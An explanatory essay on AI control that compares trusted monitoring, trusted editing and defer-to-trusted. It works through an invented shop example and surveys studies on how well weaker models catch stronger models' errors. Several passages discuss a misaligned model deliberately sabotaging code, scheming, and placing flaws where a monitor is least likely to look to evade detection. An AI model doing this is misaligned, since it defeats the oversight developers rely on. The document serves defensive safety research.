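# How the strength of a trusted model affects the trade-off between safety and usefulness in AI control

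## What a trusted model does and how its work is scored

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that studies how to get useful work from an AI model when its developer cannot be sure of the model's intentions. Many proposals pair this untrusted model with a weaker, trusted one. The untrusted model does most of the work. The developer judges the trusted model very unlikely to work against them, usually because it is too weak to do so effectively. The trusted model reads the untrusted model's output and may flag, repair or replace it before anyone uses it.

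A very weak trusted model misses faults and raises alarms over good work. But a model is chosen for this role because it can be trusted, and a very strong one may no longer deserve that trust.

### Why trust the weaker model

Developers have no test to establish that a highly capable model has good intentions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company uses security and isolation heavily during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment, the fit between a model's aims and its developer's, to prevent harm. Developers can instead argue that a weaker model, whatever its aims, lacks the skill to pursue them covertly and do serious damage.

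Google DeepMind has published an argument of this kind about Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model it released in 2025. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) explains that, under this argument, a model needs two abilities to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend). It needs the stealth of the most skilled humans, and it needs situational awareness, meaning a grasp of what it is and how people are deploying and overseeing it. DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, based on tests on proxy tasks. The model solved 2 of 5 stealth challenges and 2 of 11 situational-awareness challenges, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the model family. DeepMind's argument covers using the model inside the company, not using it as a checker, but a developer who wants to call a model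 trusted because it is weak needs a similar argument.

That argument will hold only for a limited time. The external reviewers pointed out that people want situational awareness, and some of the abilities that underlie stealth, in a product, so the developer will be working to add the abilities the argument says the model lacks. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains an example safety case for a Gemini 2.5 coding agent, with a note that any future version would probably drop the part about inability. A developer choosing a trusted model therefore wants the strongest model that still counts as too weak to scheme. That limit also restricts how well the model can spot security flaws, because a model that understands a subtle flaw well enough to spot it also knows a fair amount about how to write one.

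A trusted model that is unable to scheme could still do damage by mistake, for example if it can rewrite production code. The reviewers cite the trading firm Knight Capital, where a faulty code deployment in 2012 sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million, without any deception.

In practice, developers often use monitors above the capability ceiling for trusted models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes it as typical to have one frontier agent monitor another. OpenAI watches its internal coding agents with a frontier reasoning model, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). A frontier model is a stronger checker, but developers can no longer argue that it is safe because it is too weak to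 scheme. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of priorities shared by researchers from many countries, treats the unverified alignment of such AI overseers as a core research gap.

### Three protocols and one coding task

Suppose an online shop asks for a function that lets its staff download a customer's order history as a spreadsheet. The untrusted model writes a fast, tidy function but leaves out the check that the person asking works for the shop, so anyone who finds the web address can download any customer's orders. The code looks the same whether the model left out the check by mistake or on purpose.

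In trusted monitoring, the trusted model scores each of the untrusted model's outputs for suspiciousness, and a human reviews the most suspicious ones. Suppose the untrusted model writes a function for a shop's software and leaves out a check. If the function gets a high score, an engineer reads it and notices that the check is missing. If it gets a low score, it goes into the software unchanged.

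In trusted editing, the trusted model rewrites suspicious outputs and keeps what is useful in them. Here it would add the staff check and leave the rest of the fast function unchanged.

In defer-to-trusted, the developer discards a suspicious output and uses the trusted model's attempt instead. The shop might then get a function that does check for staff but stalls on customers with thousands of orders.

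*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts that Greenblatt and colleagues proposed a set of protocols in 2023 meant to withstand models that intentionally subvert them. Control research has compared protocols of this kind since then. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025), a broad survey, describes monitoring as only partly effective against subtle backdoors (weaknesses deliberately hidden in code) and says that editing significantly improves safety. This ranking can hold only if the trusted model is capable enough. If it cannot write a correct staff check, editing does not help the shop, but with monitoring an engineer could still write the check after the model flags the code.

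*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, raises a problem with deferring to the trusted model. A highly capable agent may take a course of action that a safer but less capable agent cannot continue or even back out of. For example, if the untrusted model has spent a month rebuilding the shop's database to an intricate design, the trusted model may be unable to write a working download function on top of it. The trusted model's attempts can therefore get worse even though the model itself has not changed.

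### Safety, usefulness and the frontier

According to Shah and colleagues, control researchers conventionally measure a protocol's usefulness under standard conditions and its safety under the worst-case assumption that the untrusted model is misaligned. To measure usefulness, they can let the untrusted model do its best on a set of tasks and calculate the share that the protocol completes correctly. To measure safety, they can have the model submit harmful outputs and calculate the share of tasks that end with nothing harmful in use. For the shop, usefulness is the share of requests that end in a working function, and safety is the share of sabotaged functions that never go live.

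The untrusted model working alone completes the most tasks, but every harmful output it submits goes into use. The trusted model working alone is safe to the extent that the developer's trust in it is justified, but it is weaker and completes only the tasks it can do unaided. Most protocols fall between these two extremes. The safety-usefulness frontier is the best safety attainable at each level of usefulness for a given set of models and budget.

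A developer can get results between the two ends without any checking, by assigning tasks to the two models at random. An even split puts both safety and usefulness halfway between the ends. On a chart with usefulness along the bottom and safety up the side, the possible splits form a straight line between the ends, and a protocol is worth having only if it lies above that line. A stronger trusted model completes more tasks unaided, so its end of the line moves towards greater usefulness and the line rises. The developer would therefore get some of the benefit of a better trusted model even without using it to check anything, and a protocol has to achieve more to be worth having.

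### Error rates, thresholds and the audit budget

A checker can make mistakes by passing bad outputs or flagging good ones. Its detection rate is the share of bad outputs it flags, and its miss rate is the share of bad outputs it passes. Its false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs it flags.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the protocol. Under trusted monitoring, it takes up an engineer's time. Under trusted editing, the trusted model needlessly rewrites working code and may break it, and under defer-to-trusted, it replaces a good function with its own attempt, though it is the weaker model. A stronger trusted model reduces the number of false alarms under all three protocols, but it reduces the harm from each one only under trusted editing and defer-to-trusted.

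Most checkers give each output a suspicion score, and the developer sets a threshold above which outputs are flagged. A lower threshold catches more bad outputs but also raises more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. Random guessing produces a diagonal line, and a better checker produces a curve that bows towards the top left corner, where every bad output is caught and there are no false alarms. Each trusted model has its own curve, and the developer chooses a point on it by setting the threshold. Because lowering the threshold can raise the detection rate without any improvement in the model, a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate that goes with it. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area beneath it, which equals the chance that a randomly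 chosen bad output gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one.

The audit budget, the share of outputs that humans or another costly checker can examine, determines which part of the curve the developer can use. If b is the share of outputs that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share flagged = b × d + (1 − b) × f,

and under trusted monitoring this share has to fit within the budget. Say the shop's untrusted model submits 1,000 changes a week, 10 of them bad, and the engineers can read 50. At one threshold the trusted model flags 8 of the bad changes and 10 percent of the good ones, which makes 107 flags, more than twice what the engineers can read. The shop has to raise the threshold until, for example, 6 bad changes and 44 good ones remain. Detection has fallen from 80 to 60 percent although the trusted model is no worse than before.

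Almost the whole budget in this example goes to false alarms, because bad changes are rare. The most relevant measure is therefore the detection rate at a false-alarm rate roughly equal to the budget, far to the left on the ROC curve. A trusted model that does very well at a 20 percent false-alarm rate may be of little use to a developer who can read only one output in a hundred.

Real budgets can be far smaller than that. Help Net Security reports that humans at Anthropic review roughly thirty summaries a week, at the end of a layered monitoring pipeline. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over five months and tens of millions of internal coding sessions, many of them from the company's own deliberate tests. That is fewer than one alert per ten thousand sessions.

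Developers can make a budget go further by running cheap checkers before expensive ones. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a system in which OpenAI first screens much of its traffic with lightweight classifiers that detect patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI sets these classifiers to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms. More expensive AI reviewers then examine what the classifiers flag, along with a random 5 percent of what they don't. Developers can use such a sample to estimate the classifiers' miss rate, which they can't work out from flagged cases alone.

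### What "strength" bundles together

A stronger trusted model can be one that is better at telling good work from bad (in the shop's case, noticing that the staff check is missing), at repairing work (adding the check without breaking the function), or at doing the task unaided (writing the whole function from scratch). Trusted monitoring needs only the ability to tell good work from bad. Trusted editing also needs the ability to repair work, while defer-to-trusted needs the ability to spot bad work and do the task unaided.

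A model's abilities to generate, critique and correct answers do not improve at the same rate. *CriticBench* (2024) tested language models on all three across five domains. Stronger models were better critics, but models that were weaker at generating answers could still judge stronger models' answers accurately, sometimes better than the stronger models could themselves. The sets of questions that a model could answer, critique and correct differed, though they overlapped more in stronger models. The models tested are now old, but the results give a reason to expect that a weak trusted model could be a decent monitor even if it is a poor substitute for the untrusted model.

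*RealCritic* (2025) rates a critique by whether the correction based on it works, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly rated critiques in isolation. This stricter standard suits trusted editing but is too strict for monitoring. A trusted model that flags the download function for the wrong reason still sends it to an engineer, who can find the real fault.

General strength is usually reported as a single number. A benchmark pass rate is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model completes correctly, and it can't distinguish between models that all complete nearly every task. An Elo rating, a method borrowed from chess, is calculated from head-to-head results. Only the difference between two ratings matters. A player rated D points above its opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), which is about 64 percent for a lead of 100 points and 91 percent for a lead of 400. Either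 measure can express the capability gap, which is how much stronger the checked model is than the checker. However, most general benchmarks test how well a model does tasks unaided, so a study that plots detection against such a score is using one ability to predict another, and the correlation may be weak.

### Honest errors and sabotage

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says effective monitoring should detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and the pursuit of unsanctioned strategies. Most of the evidence on the effect of a checker's strength concerns honest errors or overreach, where an agent does more than its user authorised. Very little of it concerns deliberate sabotage, so applying it to AI control is an inference. Shah and colleagues distinguish mistakes, where the AI system does not know that its output will lead to harm, from misalignment, where it knowingly acts against the developer's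 intent.

The inference is weakest for detection rates. Honest errors occur where the untrusted model is weak, which is often where a checker can see them. A model attempting sabotage could put the flaw where the trusted model is least likely to look, so the detection rate for honest errors is probably higher than the rate for sabotage, perhaps by more as the capability gap widens. The inference is stronger for usefulness because evaluators already measure it on ordinary work, so false-alarm rates and pass rates from that work are the right kind of evidence.

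## A worked example with a weaker and a stronger trusted model

Suppose the online shop can choose between a weaker and a stronger trusted model. The calculation below compares them under all three protocols. Its inputs are invented round numbers, and nobody has measured them for a real pair of models. The results illustrate how a protocol's parts fit together and which ones matter most, but they aren't predictions of what a real shop would get.

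### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

We assume that the suspicion scores of good outputs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of bad outputs follow the same distribution shifted upwards by d, so a larger d means that the trusted model separates bad outputs from good ones more cleanly. We write D for the detection rate from here on, because d is the standard symbol for this separation in signal-detection theory.

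Choosing a false-alarm rate f fixes the threshold. If the shop accepts false alarms on 10 percent of good outputs, the threshold is 1.28, because a tenth of the bell curve lies above that point. With d = 1, a bad output has to score at least 0.28 above the average bad output to cross the threshold, and 39 percent do. In general,

D = Φ(d + Φ⁻¹(f)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

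| False-alarm rate | Detection, d = 1 | Detection, d = 2 | Detection, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 48% | 83% |
| 10% | 39% | 76% | 96% |

In this example, the weaker trusted model has d = 1 and the stronger one has d = 2. At a 10 percent false-alarm rate, the stronger model catches about twice as many bad outputs, and at 2 percent it catches more than three times as many. Detection rates in this range are plausible. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found miss rates from below 10 percent to about 70 percent among the 22 monitors tested, though at varying false-alarm rates.

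A developer with labelled test cases can measure D and f and then calculate d = Φ⁻¹(D) − Φ⁻¹(f). Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use this split between separation and threshold to study how language models decide whether an action is warranted, such as running a humidifier in a damp room. Across 44 open models, larger models in a family were generally better at telling warranted actions from unwarranted ones, but size did not determine how readily a model said yes. Of two releases of Mistral-Small-24B with the same size, one leaned towards yes and the other towards no.

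If checkers behave in the same way, the shop has to set a new threshold whenever it changes its trusted model. Otherwise, the stronger model's default threshold might flag 2 percent of good outputs and 48 percent of bad ones, while the weaker model's threshold flags 20 percent of good outputs and 56 percent of bad ones. If the shop compared only detection rates at these thresholds, it would keep the weaker model.

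### Deferring and editing

The other inputs describe what each trusted model can do with an output after flagging it.

| Invented input | Weaker trusted model | Stronger trusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Separation d | 1 | 2 |
| t: tasks it solves unaided | 50% | 75% |
| r: flagged faults it repairs | 60% | 95% |
| e: flagged good outputs that work after its edits | 80% | 88% |

In this example, an output counts as good if it contains no sabotage, even if it fails the task. The untrusted model completes 90 percent of tasks when it does its best (u = 0.9). On honest work, the weaker trusted model's edits lower this success rate to 80 percent, and the stronger model's edits lower it to 88 percent.

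On honest work, the trusted model passes a share 1 − f of the outputs unchanged, and u of those work. Of the rest, t work under defer-to-trusted and e under trusted editing:

usefulness when deferring = (1 − f) × u + f × t

usefulness when editing = (1 − f) × u + f × e

On sabotaged work, deferring neutralises every bad output that the trusted model flags, provided that its own attempts are harmless. Editing neutralises only those that it also repairs:

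safety when deferring = D

safety when editing = r × D

At a 10 percent false-alarm rate, deferring to the weaker model gives a usefulness of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.860. Editing with the same model gives a safety of 0.6 × 0.39 = 0.23. The same steps produce the remaining figures.

| Protocol | Weaker: usefulness | Weaker: safety | Stronger: usefulness | Stronger: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
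| Defer-to-trusted | 0.860 | 0.39 | 0.885 | 0.76 |
| Trusted editing | 0.890 | 0.23 | 0.898 | 0.73 |

The stronger trusted model improves safety far more than usefulness. It handles only a tenth of honest outputs, so raising the share of tasks it can solve from half to three quarters adds just 0.025 to usefulness. The gain in detection is not scaled down in this way. Editing gains the most safety because the effects of better detection and better repair multiply. Its safety roughly triples, while the safety of deferring doubles.

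### Human audits under trusted monitoring

Suppose the shop's engineers recognise every fault in the outputs they read and leave good code alone. Trusted monitoring is then as safe as deferring, at 0.39 with the weaker trusted model and 0.76 with the stronger, and its usefulness is 0.900 with either. It would be the best protocol for both safety and usefulness if the engineers' time were free, so a fair comparison has to account for their audits.

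Of the shop's 1,000 weekly changes, 10 are bad. At a 10 percent false-alarm rate, the weaker model sends the engineers 99 good changes and about 4 bad ones, or 26 audits for every bad change caught. The stronger model sends them 99 good changes and nearly 8 bad ones, or 14 audits for each one caught. The total workload hardly changes because almost all of it is still false alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes the same limit in systems that detect break-ins on computer networks.

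The shop can use the stronger model to catch more bad changes or to reduce the number of audits. If the engineers can read only 50 changes a week, the weaker model catches 25 percent of bad changes and the stronger one catches 62 percent. The weaker model needed 103 audits to catch 39 percent of bad changes. The stronger model can catch the same share with about 15 audits, at a false-alarm rate of 1.1 percent.

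A stronger trusted model also makes each audit harder to justify. When the weaker model replaces a flagged honest output with its own attempt, the success rate falls from 90 to 50 percent, so the shop loses 0.40 of a completed task on average. An audit is worthwhile if it takes engineer time worth less than that. With the stronger model the loss is only 0.15 of a task, so an audit that takes time worth 0.25 of a task, for example, is no longer worthwhile. In that case, the shop would have engineers audit flagged outputs if it had the weaker model, and defer to the trusted model if it had the stronger one.

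### When the ranking flips

With either trusted model, deferring is safer than editing but less useful, so the better protocol depends on how much the developer values safety relative to usefulness. Let one unit of safety be the difference between stopping no sabotage and stopping all of it, and suppose the developer considers it worth λ units of usefulness. The value of a protocol is then usefulness + λ × safety.

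A developer could estimate λ from how common sabotage is and how much harm it does. If one output in 100 is bad, and each bad output that is deployed does enough harm to cancel the benefit of 25 completed tasks, λ is about 0.25. A developer who expects only one bad output in 1,000 would use 0.025.

Provost and Fawcett make the same kind of comparison for classifiers in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*. On a ROC chart, points with equal expected cost lie on straight lines. The slope of these lines is the cost of a false alarm times the share of good cases, divided by the cost of a miss times the share of bad cases. In their example, good cases outnumber bad ones five to one. If both errors cost the same, the slope is 5, and if a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the slope is one fifth. With the same two classifiers to choose from, one is best in the first case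 and the other is best in the second.

In the shop's case, editing is worth more than deferring as long as its advantage in usefulness, f × (e − t), exceeds λ times its disadvantage in safety, D × (1 − r). The two protocols are equally good when

λ = f × (e − t) / (D × (1 − r)).

Editing and deferring are equally good when λ is 0.030 / 0.156, or about 0.19, with the weaker trusted model, and 0.013 / 0.038, or about 0.34, with the stronger one. Editing is better below these values and deferring is better above them. A developer whose λ lies between 0.19 and 0.34 therefore does better by deferring to the weaker model but editing with the stronger one. At λ = 0.25, for example, deferring is worth 0.957 and editing 0.948 with the weaker model, compared with 1.076 and 1.079 with the stronger one.

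These margins are small, and they result from abilities that have opposite effects on the break-even λ. Suppose the weaker model improves in only one respect. If its d rises to 2, the break-even λ falls from 0.19 to 0.10, because the model now flags more faults that it cannot repair, and deferring removes all of them. If it learns to solve 75 percent of tasks unaided, the break-even falls to 0.03, because its replacements are nearly as good as its edits. If it learns to edit as well as the stronger model, the break-even rises to about 1.95. All three improvements together give 0.34. Strengthening the trusted model favours editing in this example because its repairs improve so much, but an improvement mainly in spotting faults would favour deferring.

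### Using the trusted model alone

The shop could also give every task to the trusted model. If the trusted model is harmless, this has a safety of 1. Its usefulness is 0.50 with the weaker model and 0.75 with the stronger one, so a protocol that uses the untrusted model must be more useful to be worthwhile when the trusted model is stronger.

In this example, a protocol can at best match the untrusted model's usefulness of 0.90 while remaining completely safe. It can therefore add at most 0.40 to the usefulness of the weaker trusted model alone, and at most 0.15 to that of the stronger one. Deferring adds 0.36 and 0.135 respectively, but loses some safety. If the trusted model could solve 90 percent of tasks unaided, the untrusted model would add no usefulness.

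Whether a stronger trusted model shrinks the actual benefit of a protocol depends on λ. At λ = 0.5, the trusted model alone is the better single-model option in both cases, and the best protocol improves on it by 0.055 with the weaker model but by only 0.017 with the stronger one. At λ = 0.25, where sabotage is penalized less, the benefit grows instead. With the weaker trusted model, the best single model is the untrusted one, worth 0.90, and deferring improves on it by 0.057. With the stronger trusted model, that model alone is worth 1.00, and editing improves on it by 0.079. Here the stronger model's better detection and repair outweigh the rise in its solo performance.

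The following table shows the best arrangement for each range of λ, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 10 percent and human audits left out.

| Best arrangement | λ with the weaker trusted model | λ with the stronger trusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted model alone | below 0.04 | below 0.003 |
| Trusted editing | 0.04 to 0.19 | 0.003 to 0.34 |
| Defer-to-trusted | 0.19 to 0.59 | 0.34 to 0.57 |
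| Trusted model alone | above 0.59 | above 0.57 |

With the stronger trusted model, hardly any developer should let the untrusted model work unchecked, and the range in which deferring is best shrinks from both ends. The point at which using the trusted model alone becomes best barely moves, because a stronger trusted model improves both its solo work and the results of deferring, and in this example the two effects nearly cancel.

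*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) describes a similar competitor, a large model used alone, in a setting without sabotage. The paper puts a dollar price on each error and compares single models with cascades, in which a small model answers first and passes a question to a larger one when it is unsure. On difficult mathematics problems, the large model alone typically did better once an error cost as little as $0.10, but one cascade beat it at error prices of up to $10,000. That cascade's small model, Llama 3.1 405B, was comparatively poor at solving the problems alone, and Zellinger and Thomson stress that a cascade's performance depends on how well the small model's uncertainty can be quantified. A trusted model could likewise be useful in a protocol if it ranks outputs well, even if it is too weak to use alone.

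### Results with other inputs

Under most changes to the inputs, the trusted model's strength still affects safety more than usefulness. Usefulness can change by at most the false-alarm rate times the improvement in the trusted model's work, a limit that doesn't apply to detection. At low false-alarm rates, usefulness therefore stays close to 0.90 with any trusted model.

The ranking flip is more fragile, because it occurs only if the stronger model repairs more than about 91 percent of the faults it flags. At 90 percent, the stronger model's break-even λ is 0.17, below the weaker model's 0.19, and in the narrow range between these values it is now better to defer with the stronger model. The flip also disappears if the stronger model can solve more than about 81 percent of tasks unaided, because editing then has too small an advantage in usefulness.

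A stricter threshold has the same effect. At a 2 percent false-alarm rate the break-even values are 0.10 and 0.11, with almost no gap between them, and at 1 percent their order reverses, to 0.08 and 0.07. This happens because stricter thresholds widen the stronger model's lead in detection, and better detection favours deferring.

The comparison so far holds both protocols to one false-alarm rate, but a false alarm reduces usefulness much less under editing, so a developer would probably flag more outputs there. At λ = 0.25 with the weaker model, the shop's best thresholds flag 17 percent of good outputs when deferring and 46 percent when editing. Editing then scores 0.976 and deferring 0.962, whereas deferring scored higher at the shared rate of 10 percent. The flip still occurs, but at λ values between about 0.41 and 1.9. A developer who compares protocols at one shared threshold can therefore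 pick the worse one.

Deferring's lead in safety also depends on the assumption that the trusted model's own attempts are harmless. The trusted model might forget the staff check too. If 5 percent of the stronger model's replacements had a similar vulnerability, deferring would neutralise only 95 percent of the bad outputs that the model flags, the same share that editing repairs. Both protocols would then have a safety of 0.73, and editing would be the better protocol at any λ.

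The formulas also assume that flagged honest tasks are of average difficulty, but they may be harder. In the simulated cascades in *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026), when confidence scores partly reflected how hard a question was for every model, the cascades passed on many questions that the later models also got wrong. A trusted model might similarly flag code because the task is hard, and then fail when it attempts the task itself.

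When the untrusted model defers to the trusted model, the loss in usefulness depends only on the difference between their success rates on the flagged tasks. If the untrusted model solves 70 percent of them and the weaker trusted model 30 percent, usefulness is still 0.860, since the difference is still 40 points. If the trusted model solves only 10 percent, usefulness drops to 0.840. Deferring can even raise usefulness if the trusted model is good at spotting the untrusted model's honest failures. If the untrusted model solved only 40 percent of the flagged tasks and the trusted model 50 percent, the shop would complete 91 percent of its tasks, more than with the untrusted model alone.

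### What the normal-score assumption hides

The example assumes two bell curves of equal width, which makes the arithmetic easy, but real scores may not have that shape. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the equal-width assumption on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered trivia questions, and the probability they assigned to their answers served as the measure of confidence. The confidence scores of right and wrong answers had different spreads in all 42 conditions. Judging by the slopes of the transformed ROC curves, the spread for wrong answers was typically between about half and five sixths of the spread for right ones. The scores of the two models trained to follow instructions also departed somewhat from a normal shape. These were small models rating their own answers, so the experiment cannot show whether good or bad outputs would have the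 wider spread when one model checks another's code.

At strict thresholds, it matters a great deal which group of scores has the wider spread. Suppose the stronger trusted model still has an area under its ROC curve of 0.92, but the spread of one group is 0.6 times that of the other. At a 2 percent false-alarm rate, the model catches 66 percent of bad outputs if their scores have the wider spread, and 25 percent if the good outputs' scores do. The equal-width formula gives 48 percent. At a 10 percent false-alarm rate, the corresponding figures are much closer, at 81, 73 and 76 percent. Two models with the same area under the curve can therefore differ by a factor of about 2.6 in the share of bad outputs they catch at the stricter threshold.

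Real scores can also bunch together. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) reports how language models scored candidate solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used much of the scale, while two Qwen3 models gave most solutions a score near 10. This bunching was stronger in the larger Qwen3 model, so the largest of the four judges did not provide the most usable range of scores. If suspicion scores bunched in the same way, the shop would have few thresholds to choose from. Flagging scores of 8 and above might raise false alarms on 4 percent of good outputs, and flagging scores of 7 and above on 15 percent, with no option in between.

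Developers can reduce the problem by using the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares ways of doing this. Among the methods that give whole-number judgments, taking the most likely score produced the most ties and the lowest accuracy. Methods with continuous scores, such as the average over the distribution, did better. A developer who switches from the most likely score to the average can set the false-alarm rate more finely without changing the trusted model.

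The example's most serious simplification is that it treats bad outputs as random draws from a fixed curve. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) uses game theory to model an inspectee who can strategically manipulate data to conceal illegal actions. If an untrusted model does the same, d is lower for sabotage than for honest errors.

Suppose d is lower by 1 for both trusted models. The stronger one then catches 39 percent of the sabotage at a 10 percent false-alarm rate. The weaker one has a d of 0 and catches 10 percent, so deferring to it does no better than giving it a random tenth of the tasks.

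## Fifteen models checking one another's answers

In the shop calculation, the separation d depends only on the trusted model, but d also depends on which model wrote the output and how hard the task is. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured these influences separately in *Variation in Verification* by having 15 language models check one another's answers to problems with known solutions. None of the models made errors on purpose, so the study is only indirectly relevant to AI control.

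Fourteen of the models were open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The fifteenth was OpenAI's GPT-4o. All fifteen date from 2024 and 2025, and today's leading models are far stronger. Each model both wrote answers and checked answers. The test set had 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 language-based reasoning problems, such as deciding whether a conclusion follows from a short passage.

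### How the study separated author, checker and difficulty

Each model answered each problem 64 times, and its share of correct answers is its pass rate on that problem. A model's average pass rate across a subject measures its ability in that subject. The average pass rate of all 15 models on a problem measures how easy that problem is.

A checker then read a problem and one answer, without a reference solution. It wrote out its reasoning and judged the answer correct or incorrect. Rejecting a wrong answer counted towards the detection rate, and rejecting a right answer counted towards the false-alarm rate.

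For each author and problem, the researchers drew 8 of the 64 answers, 4 right and 4 wrong where possible. If a weak model had solved a hard problem only once, its set contained that one right answer and 7 wrong ones. Without this balancing, a checker that accepted everything would score very well on any strong author's answers.

A strong model fails mostly on hard problems, while a weak model also fails on easy ones. To compare detection rates fairly, Zhou and colleagues therefore kept only the problems that every author model had got wrong at least once, and randomly chose one wrong answer per author model for each problem. They repeated the selection eight times and averaged the results.

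### Hard problems cause false alarms

Checkers rejected fewer right answers as problems got easier. Their detection rates showed no consistent trend with difficulty.

The reason seems to be that a checker often solves the problem itself and compares the results. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, in the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The question is how likely the two bags are to end up the same. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the smallest models, correctly answered 1/3. GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and marked Qwen's answer wrong. On hard problems, 39.1 percent of GPT-4o's false alarms involved a mistake in its own solution.

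Checkers can even do worse than chance in this way. If a question has three options and the checker always picks a wrong one, it rejects every right answer and accepts the wrong answers that match its own. Zhou and colleagues saw below-chance results on the hardest language-reasoning problems, where many questions had only three or four options.

False alarms of this kind are especially harmful under defer-to-trusted, because the trusted model replaces a good output with the same wrong answer that caused the alarm. If all the weaker trusted model's replacements for flagged good outputs failed, the shop's usefulness would fall from 0.860 to 0.81. Trusted editing carries a similar risk, since the model might change a correct answer of 1/3 to 1/5.

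### Stronger authors make errors that are harder to catch

Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 percent of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. In all three subjects, and for nearly every checker, the share of wrong answers caught fell as the answering model got stronger. The rate of false alarms, or right answers rejected, changed much less, because most checkers already accepted over 70 percent of right answers and accepted slightly more from strong models.

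Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to the kind of errors that strong models make. They had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, check wrong answers for contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. These surface errors were rarer in wrong answers from stronger models.

In one example, two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the problem asks for the probability that their sum is even. Llama-3.1-8B stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2, but its reasoning was otherwise consistent, and it got 25/36 instead of 26/36. Qwen2.5-72B caught Llama's error but accepted GPT-4o's answer, even though it had worked out the right probability when it checked Llama's.

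The trend persisted when the researchers used a larger checker, Qwen3-235B, and when they told the checker to solve the problem before judging. Two checkers that reason at length before answering also caught fewer errors by strong authors. Unlike the other checkers, these two got better at catching errors as problems got easier.

A later experiment comes closer to a fixed trusted model watching increasingly strong untrusted ones. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had the same three small commercial models judge answers from seven other models, ranging from ones with 7 or 8 billion parameters up to Grok-4. The paper scores these judgments, giving equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to answers that are easy and hard to judge without an explanation. On all five benchmarks, scores tended to be lowest for answers from the most accurate models, and the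 drop was mostly on wrong answers.

Zhu and colleagues also followed two small models through successive stages of training, so each model's size stayed constant. After preference optimisation, a stage that trains a model towards the answers raters prefer, the judges were worse at catching Tulu 3.1 8B's wrong answers to school arithmetic problems. When the judges saw an explanation with wrong answers that had fooled them without one, they caught 72 percent before this stage and 60 percent after it. Checkers may therefore miss more errors partly because the answers read better, not only because the mistakes are more sophisticated.

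*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that check citations, provides a little evidence about errors written by a newer model. It includes 90 false references written by GPT-5.1, which were the hardest group for all three checkers tested, including GPT-5.1 itself. The checkers caught between 66 and 73 percent of these references but at least 92 percent of the entries designed to fool checkers, so an attempt to deceive does not automatically make an error harder to find. The result covers only 90 references from one model, so it cannot show a trend.

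### Keeping the same trusted model as the untrusted model improves

Suppose the shop upgrades its untrusted model but keeps the same trusted one, and detection falls from 68 to 17 percent, as in the mathematics example. Of 10 bad changes a week, the trusted model would then catch fewer than 2, down from about 7.

With honest errors, the upgrade can still leave the shop better off, because the new model's errors are harder to catch but far less frequent. If the old model got half its tasks wrong and 32 percent of those errors went undetected, undetected errors made up 0.5 × 0.32 = 16 percent of its outputs. If the new model gets a tenth wrong and 83 percent of those errors go undetected, they make up 0.1 × 0.83 = 8.3 percent.

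Nothing compensates in this way for sabotage, because its frequency depends on the model's aims and not on how often it fails. If both models sabotage 10 changes a week, the number that get through rises from about 3 to about 8. A developer who tracks only the quality of the finished work could therefore see steady improvement while protection against sabotage gets worse.

Part of the fall in detection may come from leniency, since checkers also accepted more right answers from strong authors. Suppose, with invented false-alarm rates, that the trusted model flags 10 percent of the old model's good outputs and 3 percent of the new model's. The separation d is then 1.75 for the old model and 0.93 for the new one. If the developer lowers the threshold until the new model's false-alarm rate is also 10 percent, detection rises from 17 to 36 percent, still far below the old model's 68 percent.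 This gain is a good reason to reset the threshold whenever the untrusted model changes.

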